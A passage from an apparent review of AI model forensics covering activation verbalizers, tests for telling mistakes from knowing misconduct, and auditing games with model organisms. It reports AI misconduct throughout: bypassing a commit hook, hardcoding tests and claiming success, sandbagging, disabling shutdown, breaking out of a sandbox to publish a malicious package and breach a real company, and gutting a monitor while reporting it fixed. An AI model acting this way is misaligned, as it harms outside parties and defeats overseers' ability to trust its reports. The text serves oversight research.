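The method can miss awareness too. On the blackmail evaluation, it flagged fewer transcripts than simply reading the model's text. Fifty tokens are a small sample of a response thousands of tokens long, and even the tokens next to an explicit remark about being tested gave no sign of awareness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare conditions, not to estimate what the model believed in absolute terms. In a single run, the lack of any reference to a test is therefore weak evidence that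 the model thought the situation was real.

### Asking questions about activations

Other verbalizers are trained to answer questions about activations. Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, describes LatentQA, which trains a copy of the target model to do this. Researchers give the target an instruction, such as to adopt a persona, followed by an ordinary message, and save the activations from the message alone. Another model writes questions and answers about the instruction, and the copy learns to answer the questions from the saved activations. In one of Pan's examples, a model playing Alan Turing and one playing Claude Shannon could give similar replies, but the activations help tell the two personas apart.

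*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach with more varied training, including classification tasks and predicting the text around an activation. In the paper's main example, a model had learned to make the user guess the word "tree" without ever writing it. The activation oracle revealed both the word and the goal.

An oracle is useful for following up a suspicion, but the question can suggest the answer. If an investigator asks whether the model has inferred that the user is Russian, the oracle may answer yes only because the question makes that plausible. An NLA that mentions Russian without being prompted gives stronger evidence. Oracles are also sensitive to wording. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simple rewordings changed scores by about ten percentage points.

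*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that some oracles tended to answer "No" to any yes-or-no question. On one test for sycophancy, an oracle's answers were right half the time, no better than chance. But the probabilities it assigned to "Yes" and "No" separated the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. An investigator should therefore compare these probabilities across several transcripts instead of accepting a single "No".

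The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, needs no second model to write descriptions. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in an activation would change the final layer's activations at that token and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J, and apply it to the activation h that they want to read:

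word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next words. The norm step rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging over many prompts is meant to pick out concepts the model is ready to put into words in general, not just the ones it was about to use in one context.

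In alignment tests, the lens sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional", and removing those representations could reveal harmful behaviour that the model had otherwise concealed. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit biased reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code.

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate. "Trick" might mean that the model is planning a trick or that it suspects the user of one. Anthropic also reports that models can write fluently and recall simple facts without the representations that the lens reads, so the lens may show nothing about an action that needs little deliberation.

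| Tool | What the investigator supplies | What the tool returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | A score for that property | Misses everything else |
| NLA | An activation | A few snippets of text | Invents details |
| Activation oracle | Activations and a question | An answer | The question can suggest the answer |
| Jacobian lens | An activation | A ranked list of words | Doesn't show how the words relate |

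### Whether the description comes from the activation

Activations contain much of the text that the model has just read. A verbalizer might therefore reconstruct the text and describe what any reader would infer from it. The verbalizer is also a language model, so it may add facts from its own knowledge that the target never considered. In either case, an investigator would learn nothing about the target beyond what they could infer from reading the text.

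In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested whether these methods convey privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internals but not from its inputs and outputs. They studied LIT, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA data, and Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into another copy of the model without extra training. They used small models from the Llama and Ministral families for both.

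One study tested verbalizers, which translate a model's activations into words, on an established test that asks for facts such as a country's currency. It compared them with the same model given only the text and the question. For Llama, a verbalizer called LIT and the text-only model both averaged 64%. For Ministral, the text-only model did better, with 68% against 61%. The study also trained a model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, then had another model answer the questions from the recovered text. This method did at least as well as LIT on four of the six kinds of fact. High scores on this test therefore don't show that a verbalizer has read anything from the activations beyond the input text.

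In the next experiments, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people, then had a verbalizer without that training answer questions about those people. When the biographies fitted stereotypes suggested by the people's names, LIT gave the right country 72% of the time. This fell to 3% when the researchers shuffled the details between people, and to zero when both the people and the details were pure fantasy.

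In a reversed version of the experiment, only the verbalizer had been trained on the fantasy biographies. LIT still gave the favourite food from the biography 45% of the time. This is the more worrying failure, because an investigator would attribute to the target information that came only from the verbalizer.

Some of the low scores may have occurred because the details were hard to read from the target's activations by any method. In a version where both models had learned the biographies, a probe trained directly on those activations averaged only 25% across six kinds of detail, about the same as LIT. Li and colleagues also did not test NLAs. But their results show why an investigator can't assume that a plausible description reflects what the target's activations encode.

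The same problem affects the hidden-goal audit. The researchers built that NLA from the model organism, so the verbalizer had also learned about the invented Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that NLA training drew out this existing knowledge. That is useful for finding out what a model has learned, but less useful for explaining a particular action, because the verbalizer may supply a fact that the target had learned but was not using at the time.

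*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) avoids that overlap. It applied verbalizers to twelve models that had learned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon". The verbalizers had been trained on the original models, which had never learned the secret. Their descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions. The verbalizers can't have learned the secret in training, but they might have inferred it from the hints in the text. Giving the same text to an ordinary language model would be a suitable control. If that model names the word just as often, the activations may have added nothing.

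Karvonen and colleagues made this kind of text-only comparison in the CHIVE experiments, where neither NLAs, activation oracles nor sparse autoencoders improved Claude Opus 4.8's predictions. Opus did take the tools' output into account. The tools sometimes revealed a useful association, but in other cases they missed the relevant information or misled Opus, which offset the gains.

The NLA's descriptions usually covered both the phrase that an edit would change and the resulting behaviour, but they explicitly stated that the phrase caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. Training on reconstruction does little to reward a verbalizer for including causes. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) similarly found that reconstructing activations more accurately does not necessarily reproduce a model's behaviour more accurately.

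### Invented detail

NLAs often get the subject right and the details wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the text gave a performer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly referred to someone's real name but gave three different names, all wrong.

Lek and colleagues checked the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The source text did not support, or contradicted, between 76% and 93% of the NLAs' claims. These claims are not all false, because a correct statement about something the model had inferred would also count as unsupported. The descriptions still contained plenty of information. Another model could use them alone to pick the true continuation of a text from ten options at least 96% of the time.

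When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three models, unsupported claims and bad writing increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Either way, more training of this kind doesn't seem to fix the problem. Flow-NLA, Lek and colleagues' alternative, rewards descriptions for capturing the range of activations they could apply to instead of a single activation. This limited the increase, but the reward still doesn't require claims to be true.

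Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, attributes such failures to the reward, which never requires a description to rule anything out. In a draft study of one NLA, he used its own reconstructor to test which of two descriptions better matched an activation. The reconstructor picked out the true description in all 320 comparisons with a description from a different conversation. When the alternative differed from the true description by one false claim, its accuracy was only 60.2% (standard error 6.7 points), which is compatible with guessing.

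Claims about motive often depend on such small differences. "The agent recognised the script as a monitor" and "the agent took the script for old logging" describe the same file and the same action, and differ only in what the agent believed. When Claude Mythos Preview worked around a block on a permissions flag, the evidence that it thought the workaround was legitimate came from an activation verbalizer. Denamganaï tested only claims about the text, so the reliability of verbalizer claims about a model's beliefs is still unknown.

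### How to check a description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading NLA descriptions for their themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across nearby tokens. They compared the descriptions of the last ten tokens of each text and found that recurring claims were more likely to be true. This safeguard is easy to apply, but neighbouring activations share much of their content, so mistakes can recur too. The researchers could check only claims about the text, so it remains an assumption that recurrence is as good a sign for claims about what the model was thinking.

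Another check is to delete a claim and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. On average, deleting a true claim worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the result is too noisy to show whether any single claim is true.

An investigator can ask an oracle the same question several times. In one test by Bauer and colleagues, an oracle named a secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. When they took ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases were left. Repetition also can't expose a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

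Intervention is a better test because it doesn't rely on another description. The investigator edits the NLA's description, has the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and steers the target along the difference:

new h = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖, where Δ = rebuilt(edited text) − rebuilt(original text)

Here ‖h‖ is the length of h, and α sets the steering strength. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, and at the end of the first line the NLA's description indicated that the model planned to end the second with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the references to a rabbit in the description with references to a mouse. With strong enough steering, the model stopped using "rabbit", but the method worked only about half the time and some of the new lines were odd.

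A second experiment comes closer to testing a motive. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description and steered the model to match, it gave odd numbers more often than when they steered it in a random direction. The edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, so the steering did not simply promote the desired answer.

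Šekrst and Geld accept that the steered state affected the choice but question whether it was a belief about reward. The steering might work like a new line in the prompt stating that even numbers lose points. The original behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt and did not recur when the researchers used the public version of the model.

The compute required limits all these checks. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so describing every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical. Investigators have to choose which passages to examine, and can easily keep looking until they find an incriminating description. They should choose the positions before reading any descriptions, and examine the same positions in runs where the model behaved well.

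## Telling a mistake from knowing misconduct

A model's activations or chain of thought can suggest that it knew it was doing wrong, but an investigator still has to test this against the model's behaviour. It helps to ask separately whether the model intended the act, whether it knew the act was unwanted, and whether it would do the same in other situations.

An agent may delete a monitoring script by accident, for example because its clean-up command matched more files than it expected. Deleting the script on purpose may also be a mistake, if the agent thought the engineer had asked for that. Whether the agent would do the same in other jobs doesn't change whether this act was a mistake, but it should strongly affect what the developer does next.

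The table lists four tests that provide evidence about intent and knowledge. An investigator can check whether the behaviour carries over by repeating the tests in unrelated tasks that give the model the same incentive to misbehave.

| Test | Bears on | Result that favours a mistake | Result that favours misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarify the instruction | Knowledge | The behaviour stops | The behaviour continues, although the model has read the clarification |
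| Present the run as somebody else's and ask for a judgement | Knowledge | The model approves of the act | The model condemns the act |
| Vary the cost of complying | Intent | The rate stays the same | The model breaks the rule more often when obeying takes more effort |
| Offer a chance to disclose or conceal | Knowledge | The model mentions the act freely | The model hides the act |

### Kimi K2 Thinking's shortcuts

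The type-checking case from *Model Incrimination* uses three of these tests. Kimi K2 Thinking had to set up a hook, a program that checks the code whenever somebody commits a change (saves it to the project's history). It then had to commit a small marker file. The hook blocked that commit because the library already contained type errors, and in 13% of runs Kimi used the forbidden workaround instead of fixing them.

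According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, Kimi's reasoning often included remarks such as "Fixing the errors would be a lot of work", and it also contained claims that Kimi's approach was more proper than the user's. The remarks suggest that Kimi was avoiding effort, but the claims suggest that it may have sincerely believed it should leave the errors alone.

The researchers first examined Kimi's intent. Kimi used the workaround less often as they reduced the number of errors. They also asked Kimi in the third person what to do about the errors. If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes have advised leaving the errors alone, but it never did. They concluded that Kimi has a real tendency to choose actions that take less effort.

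That conclusion is fairly secure because two different predictions came true. The falling rate alone would be weaker evidence. A library with fewer errors is also easier to repair, so a model that tried to fix everything, failed and then resorted to a workaround would show the same pattern. An investigator could check for this by counting how many errors Kimi tried to fix before it gave up.

The third-person answers show only what Kimi can recognise when someone asks. It may not have recognised the same thing during the work, so the answers don't settle whether it knew that it was doing wrong. In the secret-number setting, Kimi often called its own cheating legitimate but never approved of the same run when the researchers presented it as somebody else's. In the type-checking runs, it may likewise have persuaded itself that the user would accept the workaround.

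The researchers therefore gave Kimi a chance to hide the workaround by letting it choose the scope of a review of its work. A broad review would expose the workaround, while a narrow one would miss it. If Kimi knew that the user would disapprove, it should have chosen the narrow review more often after taking a shortcut than after fixing all the errors. The comparison with honest runs matters because Kimi might prefer narrow reviews for an unrelated reason. The researchers never saw the predicted difference.

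They report no substantial evidence of misalignment but add that they could easily be wrong. Kimi may have recognised the review as a test and behaved well for that reason. It may not have worked out which option would expose the workaround. Or it may have been willing to cut a corner but unwilling to cover it up. In that case, it could have known that the user would object and still have chosen the broad review. The sample is also small, since a 13% rate leaves only about 13 shortcuts to examine in every 100 runs.

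Kimi's possible unwillingness to cover up is the hardest of these confounds to remove, because even a better-designed review would measure concealment rather than knowledge. An investigator could more easily test for possible confusion about the options by instructing Kimi to use the workaround secretly and seeing whether it then chose the narrow review. If it did, it evidently understood the options, and its failure to choose the narrow review in the original experiment would be more informative.

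### What disclosure shows

The coding tasks in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* show that knowledge and concealment are only loosely connected. Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run by treating the test that contradicted the specification as a special case. In a binary search task, it added a line that returned the expected value for the test's exact list and target, and kept a correct algorithm for all other inputs. It then reported that all the tests passed. It did not explain the conflict in any of its 120 runs.

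Gemini's code is better evidence of what it knew than its silence. It would be hard to write an exception for one input and leave the algorithm right for all the others without realizing that the test and the specification disagreed. That doesn't prove Gemini expected the user to object, because it may have thought the user only wanted the tests to pass. But a user who only wanted that would hardly have minded a sentence explaining the exception.

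Kimi K3 usually described the conflict and asked the team to correct the test, but it still broke the rule. The paper calls this "disclosed cheating". The disclosure shows that Kimi knew about the conflict too, so its conduct may have been misaligned by the definition used in model forensics. But the practical risk is much smaller because the team can read the explanation and reject the code. A test of concealment is therefore better at identifying a model whose reports the developer can't trust than at establishing what the model knew.

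Anthropic came to a similar view of its own models after they broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence of its actions, but still classified the conduct as misaligned.

### When a clearer instruction ends the behaviour

Clarifying instructions gives the most convincing results when the original instructions conflicted. The models that Rajamanoharan and Nanda studied disabled a shutdown mechanism, seemingly to preserve themselves, but they stopped doing so once the instructions gave the shutdown priority over the math problems.

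A model that wanted above all to keep running would have had just as much reason to resist after the clarification, so the result is strong evidence against a powerful drive to survive. It doesn't exclude a weak one that influences the model only when its instructions are ambiguous. To test for that, an investigator would have to keep the ambiguity and change what the shutdown meant, for example by having the mechanism end the task without affecting the model. If the models disabled the mechanism just as often, the wish to finish the problems would be enough to explain their behavior.

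DeepSeek R1 also almost stopped deliberately failing the arithmetic test when the materials were clearer. It had often taken the document about the consequences of a high score as an instruction to underperform. A human would be unlikely to make this mistake, since the document contains no request for a low score. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests that the mistake comes from reinforcement learning. Files in a training task are usually there to help complete it, so a model may learn to treat any surprising document as a hint about what to do.

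Researchers can test this explanation with a document that describes a consequence that doesn't affect R1, such as the developers moving to another project. If R1 treats every surprising document as a hint, it should underperform in this case too. If it underperforms only when the document describes R1 losing its arithmetic skills or its chance of deployment, a general habit of following documents can't be the whole explanation.

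### The dispute over o3

Apollo Research and OpenAI had already run experiments of this kind on OpenAI's o3, reported in the 2025 paper *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They varied the user's request and the consequence of a high score, and concluded that neither following instructions nor trying to satisfy an assumed grader fully explained why o3 sandbagged. o3 seemed to do so at least partly to avoid the consequences of a high score for its deployment or abilities.

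The team that studied R1 found that two of its clarifications also eliminated sandbagging in o3, and initially wrote that confusion fully explained the behaviour in both models. A researcher on the 2025 paper objected, and the two sides publicly debated what each experiment could show.

Part of the argument concerned how explicit the instructions had to be to stop o3 from sandbagging. The sandbagging rate fell gradually as the instructions became plainer. The R1 team pointed out that this would happen whether the model was confused or wanted to be deployed. Plainer instructions would lead a confused model to give them more weight than the document, and would also make a model that wanted to be deployed more likely to comply.

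Varying the consequences of a high score was a better test. In the Apollo and OpenAI experiments, o3 sandbagged when a high score threatened its deployment or its abilities, but not when a high score had other consequences, which served as controls. The R1 team had another explanation for this result too. The user's request began by saying that the developers wanted to see whether the model could be deployed. A threat to deployment conflicts with that statement, but a threat to the developers' jobs, for example, does not. So o3 might have failed on purpose because it thought the user wanted it deployed.

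The Apollo researcher replied with results from a wider set of experiments, using a sample of 200 per condition. Many versions of the request left out the sentence about deployment, and o3 still sandbagged to a statistically significant degree in many of them when its deployment or abilities were at stake. It did not do so in any version under the control consequences. The R1 team accepted that this answered its objection.

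They also disagreed about the clarifications. The Apollo researcher did not consider them evidence of anything, because some combination of edits would probably stop almost any misbehaviour, including that of a model trained to sandbag. The R1 team replied that it had designed the edits for R1, to change only the model's understanding of what the user wanted, and had then applied them unchanged to o3, rather than searching for edits that worked. It had also ruled out telling the model not to sandbag.

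Choosing an edit in advance is a good answer to the charge of searching for one that works, but the edit can still have side effects, such as making deployment less prominent. The consequence test is less prone to this problem because it keeps the request the same and changes only what follows from a high score.

On balance, the evidence supports the claim that consequences for o3 itself caused some of its sandbagging. The Apollo researcher says the experiments establish only this. They don't show how much of the sandbagging had this cause, or that o3 valued its own survival, which the paper doesn't claim. o3 may still have thought the user would be unhappy to lose a model that could do arithmetic, but the results make this less likely. The R1 team withdrew its wording about o3, explaining that it had never investigated that model rigorously. It still thinks R1 was confused, but agreed that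 the consequence test would be worth giving to R1.

A more general complaint was that people are too quick to explain a model's behavior by saying it was confused. According to the Apollo researcher, this is the usual reaction at AI companies, and most of the work on the 2025 paper went into collecting evidence against that explanation. Reasoning models can also rationalize what they are about to do by concluding that the user wanted it. The chain of thought will then contain signs of confusion whether or not confusion affected the decision. Investigators who accept confusion as the explanation whenever it is possible will miss real misconduct.

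The complaint applies especially to more capable models. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* makes the related point that a competent misaligned model would probably choose situations where it could plausibly deny bad intent. But models do make strange mistakes, and R1's reading of the document seems to have been one. The best protection is to make the claim of confusion as specific as the claim of misconduct. An investigator should state what the model misunderstood, and predict that correcting the misunderstanding will stop the behaviour and that the same misunderstanding will have the same effect when the model has nothing to gain.

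### Claude Mythos 5 and the simulated internet

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. It initially called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it withdrew this innocent explanation and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

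In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret text. Its instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment had left a connection open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter a security company's database.

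Mythos 5 had a real excuse at the start because its instructions were false. To find out how much of its behaviour this excused, Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each tool result from the incident, without anything that came before it. These instances judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, only 1% of Mythos 5's actions were followed by clear recognition of such evidence. The comparison shows that the model was able to recognise the evidence, but not that it secretly did so. The separate instances had not read the false instructions, and sincerely believing them would have affected how Mythos 5 interpreted everything else.

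The change in Mythos 5's answers over time is harder to excuse. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, around action 70, it acknowledged that they might in up to about 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package around action 1,400. Signs that the internet was real had accumulated in the transcript in the meantime, so a model that weighed them fairly should have become less sure that it was in a simulation.

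Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not see (27% of answers) than when it was an ordinary question (13%). When it acknowledged possible harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It then claimed to be certain that nothing was real in 56% of cases, and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 1–2% or less when asked why it was proceeding.

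Anthropic then edited the evidence and resampled the model's actions from just before it committed to the upload. With stronger signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real in 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. These signs had no clear effect on how often it acted outside its sandbox, which it did in about 45% of continuations either way. Its actions changed only when a tool's output stated bluntly that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica. Mythos 5 then never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

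A model that sincerely believed in the simulation should stop when it learns the truth, and Mythos 5 mostly did. It seems unwilling to attack a system when it can't deny that the system is real. But a model that attacks just as often after writing that its target may be real isn't relying on a belief that the target is fake. The distinction between mistakes and misalignment doesn't fit this behaviour well, because it depends on whether the model knew, and Mythos 5 seems to have avoided finding out. It never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and recklessness, and found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

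Measurements of the model's activations added little. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, a natural language autoencoder's description contained a signal that the situation was real. Anthropic considers these results inconclusive by themselves. Some descriptions of the model's later answers mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but that phrase may just be a fair summary of an answer that argues for continuing.

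An instruction can quickly lose its effect. In one set of reruns, Mythos 5 read a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped at once in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when three of its own turns came in between. A clarification may therefore fail because of where the investigator put it, so it is worth trying it in several places before concluding that the model understood and didn't care.

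Models also attacked real systems in two other incidents from the same investigation, but the explanations were different. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. The attack was close to an ordinary mistake about permission, though a careless one, because the model almost never checked its assumption.

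The other incident involved an internal research model whose assigned target had shut down partway through the exercise. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly decided that it was a replica, and attacked its target's neighbours on the network. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. When Anthropic resampled from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of continuations, so the original stop was mostly luck and is weak evidence that the model would not knowingly harm a real company.

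Changing the instructions revealed more. When Anthropic gave this model a command for ending the task if the environment had failed, and promised no penalty for using it, the model always gave up within four turns of losing its target. This large effect suggests that pressure to complete the task had influenced the model's reasoning about the replica. The original exercise had offered no such option. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recommends that practice environments always include a legitimate course of action, since otherwise it is unclear what a well-behaved model should do.

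These findings also affect how companies monitor their models. Anthropic tested new monitors that read the chain of thought for sabotage and extreme recklessness, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated claims about a simulation led them to classify its actions as harming nobody.

### Whether the model would do it again

Anthropic built a simulated copy of the exercise to see whether newer models share the tendency. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was a simulation, which was true here. The drop is encouraging, but the experiment can't show what the newer models would do if they made the same claim on the real internet.

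*Model Incrimination* tests predictions about when reward hacking should occur, and infers that it is strategic in frontier models, the most capable ones available, but not in weaker models. A model that cheats strategically should cheat more when honest work is unlikely to succeed, while one that cheats out of habit may do it even when the honest solution is easy. Kimi K2 Thinking behaved strategically in this sense in the secret-number runs, where it rarely cheated once an ordinary search was certain to find the number.

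A strategic pattern of cheating is good evidence of intent, and it gives the developer reason to expect similar cheating in other tasks where honest work is difficult. It is much weaker evidence that the model knew it was misbehaving. A model can choose to cheat because that is the surest way to a high score and still believe the user wants a high score.

Some behaviour may be impossible to classify from a single run. Models often present unfinished or faulty work as a success, and *If we had a misalignment warning shot* says it is unclear whether this is misalignment or a lack of ability. It suggests comparing many runs to see whether the behaviour becomes more common when the task is harder, when oversight is weaker or when the model has something to gain. An increase with difficulty would fit either explanation, because a model that lacks ability will also fail more often at hard tasks.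 An increase under weaker oversight would be stronger evidence of misalignment, since a model's ability shouldn't depend on how closely its work is checked.

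## Measuring error rates and weighing the evidence

How much weight a test result deserves depends on how often misaligned and aligned models would each produce it. Researchers can't measure these rates on ordinary models because they don't know for certain why those models act as they do. So they practise on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a flaw, and see whether an investigator who doesn't know the flaw can find it.

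### Auditing games

In a 2025 test of this kind, Anthropic researchers trained a model to exploit biases in reward models and to hide that it was doing so, a design Anthropic later reused to test natural language autoencoders. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it. With only four teams, the Wilson confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 30% to 95%, and the same people can't repeat the test once they know the answer.

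A technique that works on one model organism may also fail on a close copy. In the original game, having the model write the user's next message revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a description of an assistant's odd behaviour did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B with a different training method. Both techniques worked on the copy until the researchers trained it to conceal its goal, after which the rates fell to nearly zero. They took only 100 samples with each technique. At a true rate of 1.2%, that many samples would reveal nothing about three times in ten, so only the fall from 11.4% is clearly real.

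They found a sparse autoencoder feature that was active wherever the copy exploited a bias, such as when it added needless decimals or recommended films. In the original Llama model, the feature was active mainly on technical and scientific text. Nobody has played the game with this copy, so it is unclear whether an investigator would have understood what the feature meant.

A game also needs benign models, or it can't measure false alarms. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used two benign models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage. An automated auditor generated about 2,100 transcripts. Sam Bowman, who does this job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of being one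 and each benign model less than 50%.

Guessing would get all five models right at most 3.5% of the time, so the audit can evidently catch blatant saboteurs. But two benign models are far too few to measure the false alarm rate. An audit that wrongly flagged 78% of benign models would still clear both about one time in 20.

The automated auditor's overall report and average scores exposed only one saboteur. Its summaries of individual transcripts nearly always identified the sabotage, but this evidence got lost among thousands of transcripts in which the models, including the benign ones, behaved erratically. Bowman found most of the incriminating examples by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

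One of those transcripts closely resembles the standard example of an agent that damages its monitor. An engineer asked one of the saboteur models to fix a monitoring service that kept running out of memory. The model made the functions that look for deception and self-preservation return empty results, then reported that the service was fixed. A confused model could have made the same edits. The researchers trained this model organism to sabotage, so they know its tendency. But they can't be certain that the tendency explains a particular act, because even the benign models sometimes introduced flaws that looked like subtle sabotage.

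Good behaviour can be just as ambiguous. Another saboteur mentioned its hidden goal in its reasoning, considered that refusing an unauthorised request might earn it more freedom to do damage later, and then refused. This transcript would have looked reassuring in an audit that counted only bad acts.

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar game with models that deliberately underperformed, and found no single method that reliably detected them. Probes and sparse autoencoders helped, but they were fragile and prone to error. Further training on the test tasks worked well for removing the underperformance but less well for detecting it.

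### What helped investigators in AuditBench

AuditBench makes such games repeatable by replacing the human investigators with an AI agent. It has 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation when discussing specific laws, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues taught each behaviour in two ways, with conversations in which an assistant shows it or with documents that describe it. They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One used answers that revealed nothing, and the other, KTO, also penalised confessions. These combinations give four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

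The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeds if another model judges that at least one guess is right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool. The table gives the average success rates for some of the tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
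|---|---|---|
| None | | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The model continues raw text, and a helper model writes many varied openings | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The model writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The model continues answers whose first words the helper wrote | 51.6% |
| These three tools without the helper | The investigator has to write the openings itself | 34.5–35.0% |
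| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of conversations by an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The investigator also sees answers with activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's output. But most of their advantage came from models trained on documents, where text completion with a helper succeeded in more than 80% of runs. That tool elicits the kind of text the model was trained on, so this result may not hold for models that acquired a flaw in some other way. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and then with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

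Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but lowered it by three or four points on models with KTO training.

Tools that used activations could be very useful in single cases. With ordinary chat, the investigator identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8 by revealing features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the investigator to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, but two of the tools with a helper reached 15 without access to activations. No tool that used activations helped to find the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. User sampling did, because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

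Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. In other runs, a tool distracted it from a better approach. When it read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it otherwise did, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. The investigator also sometimes missed what good evidence meant. Features for competitive programming were active in a model that hardcoded test answers, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code.

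Honesty steering did the most harm. Models often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the investigator pursued these false confessions. So a confession under steering is poor evidence of misalignment unless investigators know how often aligned models confess under the same steering.

These success rates are not direct estimates of how accurate a forensic finding would be. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so AuditBench doesn't measure how often the investigator would accuse a clean model. The investigator also succeeds if only one of ten guesses is right, whereas someone writing a forensic report has to commit to a conclusion. And the investigator has to discover what a model does, while someone investigating an incident usually knows what the model did and wants to know why.

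### Whether trained flaws are too easy to find

Success on model organisms may also make methods look better than they are. Most model organisms are made by fine-tuning (further training) a model on a single subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that this leaves traces that are mostly absent after ordinary training.

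The researchers compared 33 model organisms with the models they were made from. They ran both versions on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the extra training and averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. This average revealed a great deal about the training. When the researchers translated it into words, they got "culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking. They also took the average for a model trained on risky financial advice, added it to that model's activations, and asked for a joke about a barista. The model wrote about high-growth stocks.

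An AI investigator with these clues and five chances to question the models identified the general subject of the training for 91% of organisms. Without the clues, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 chances.

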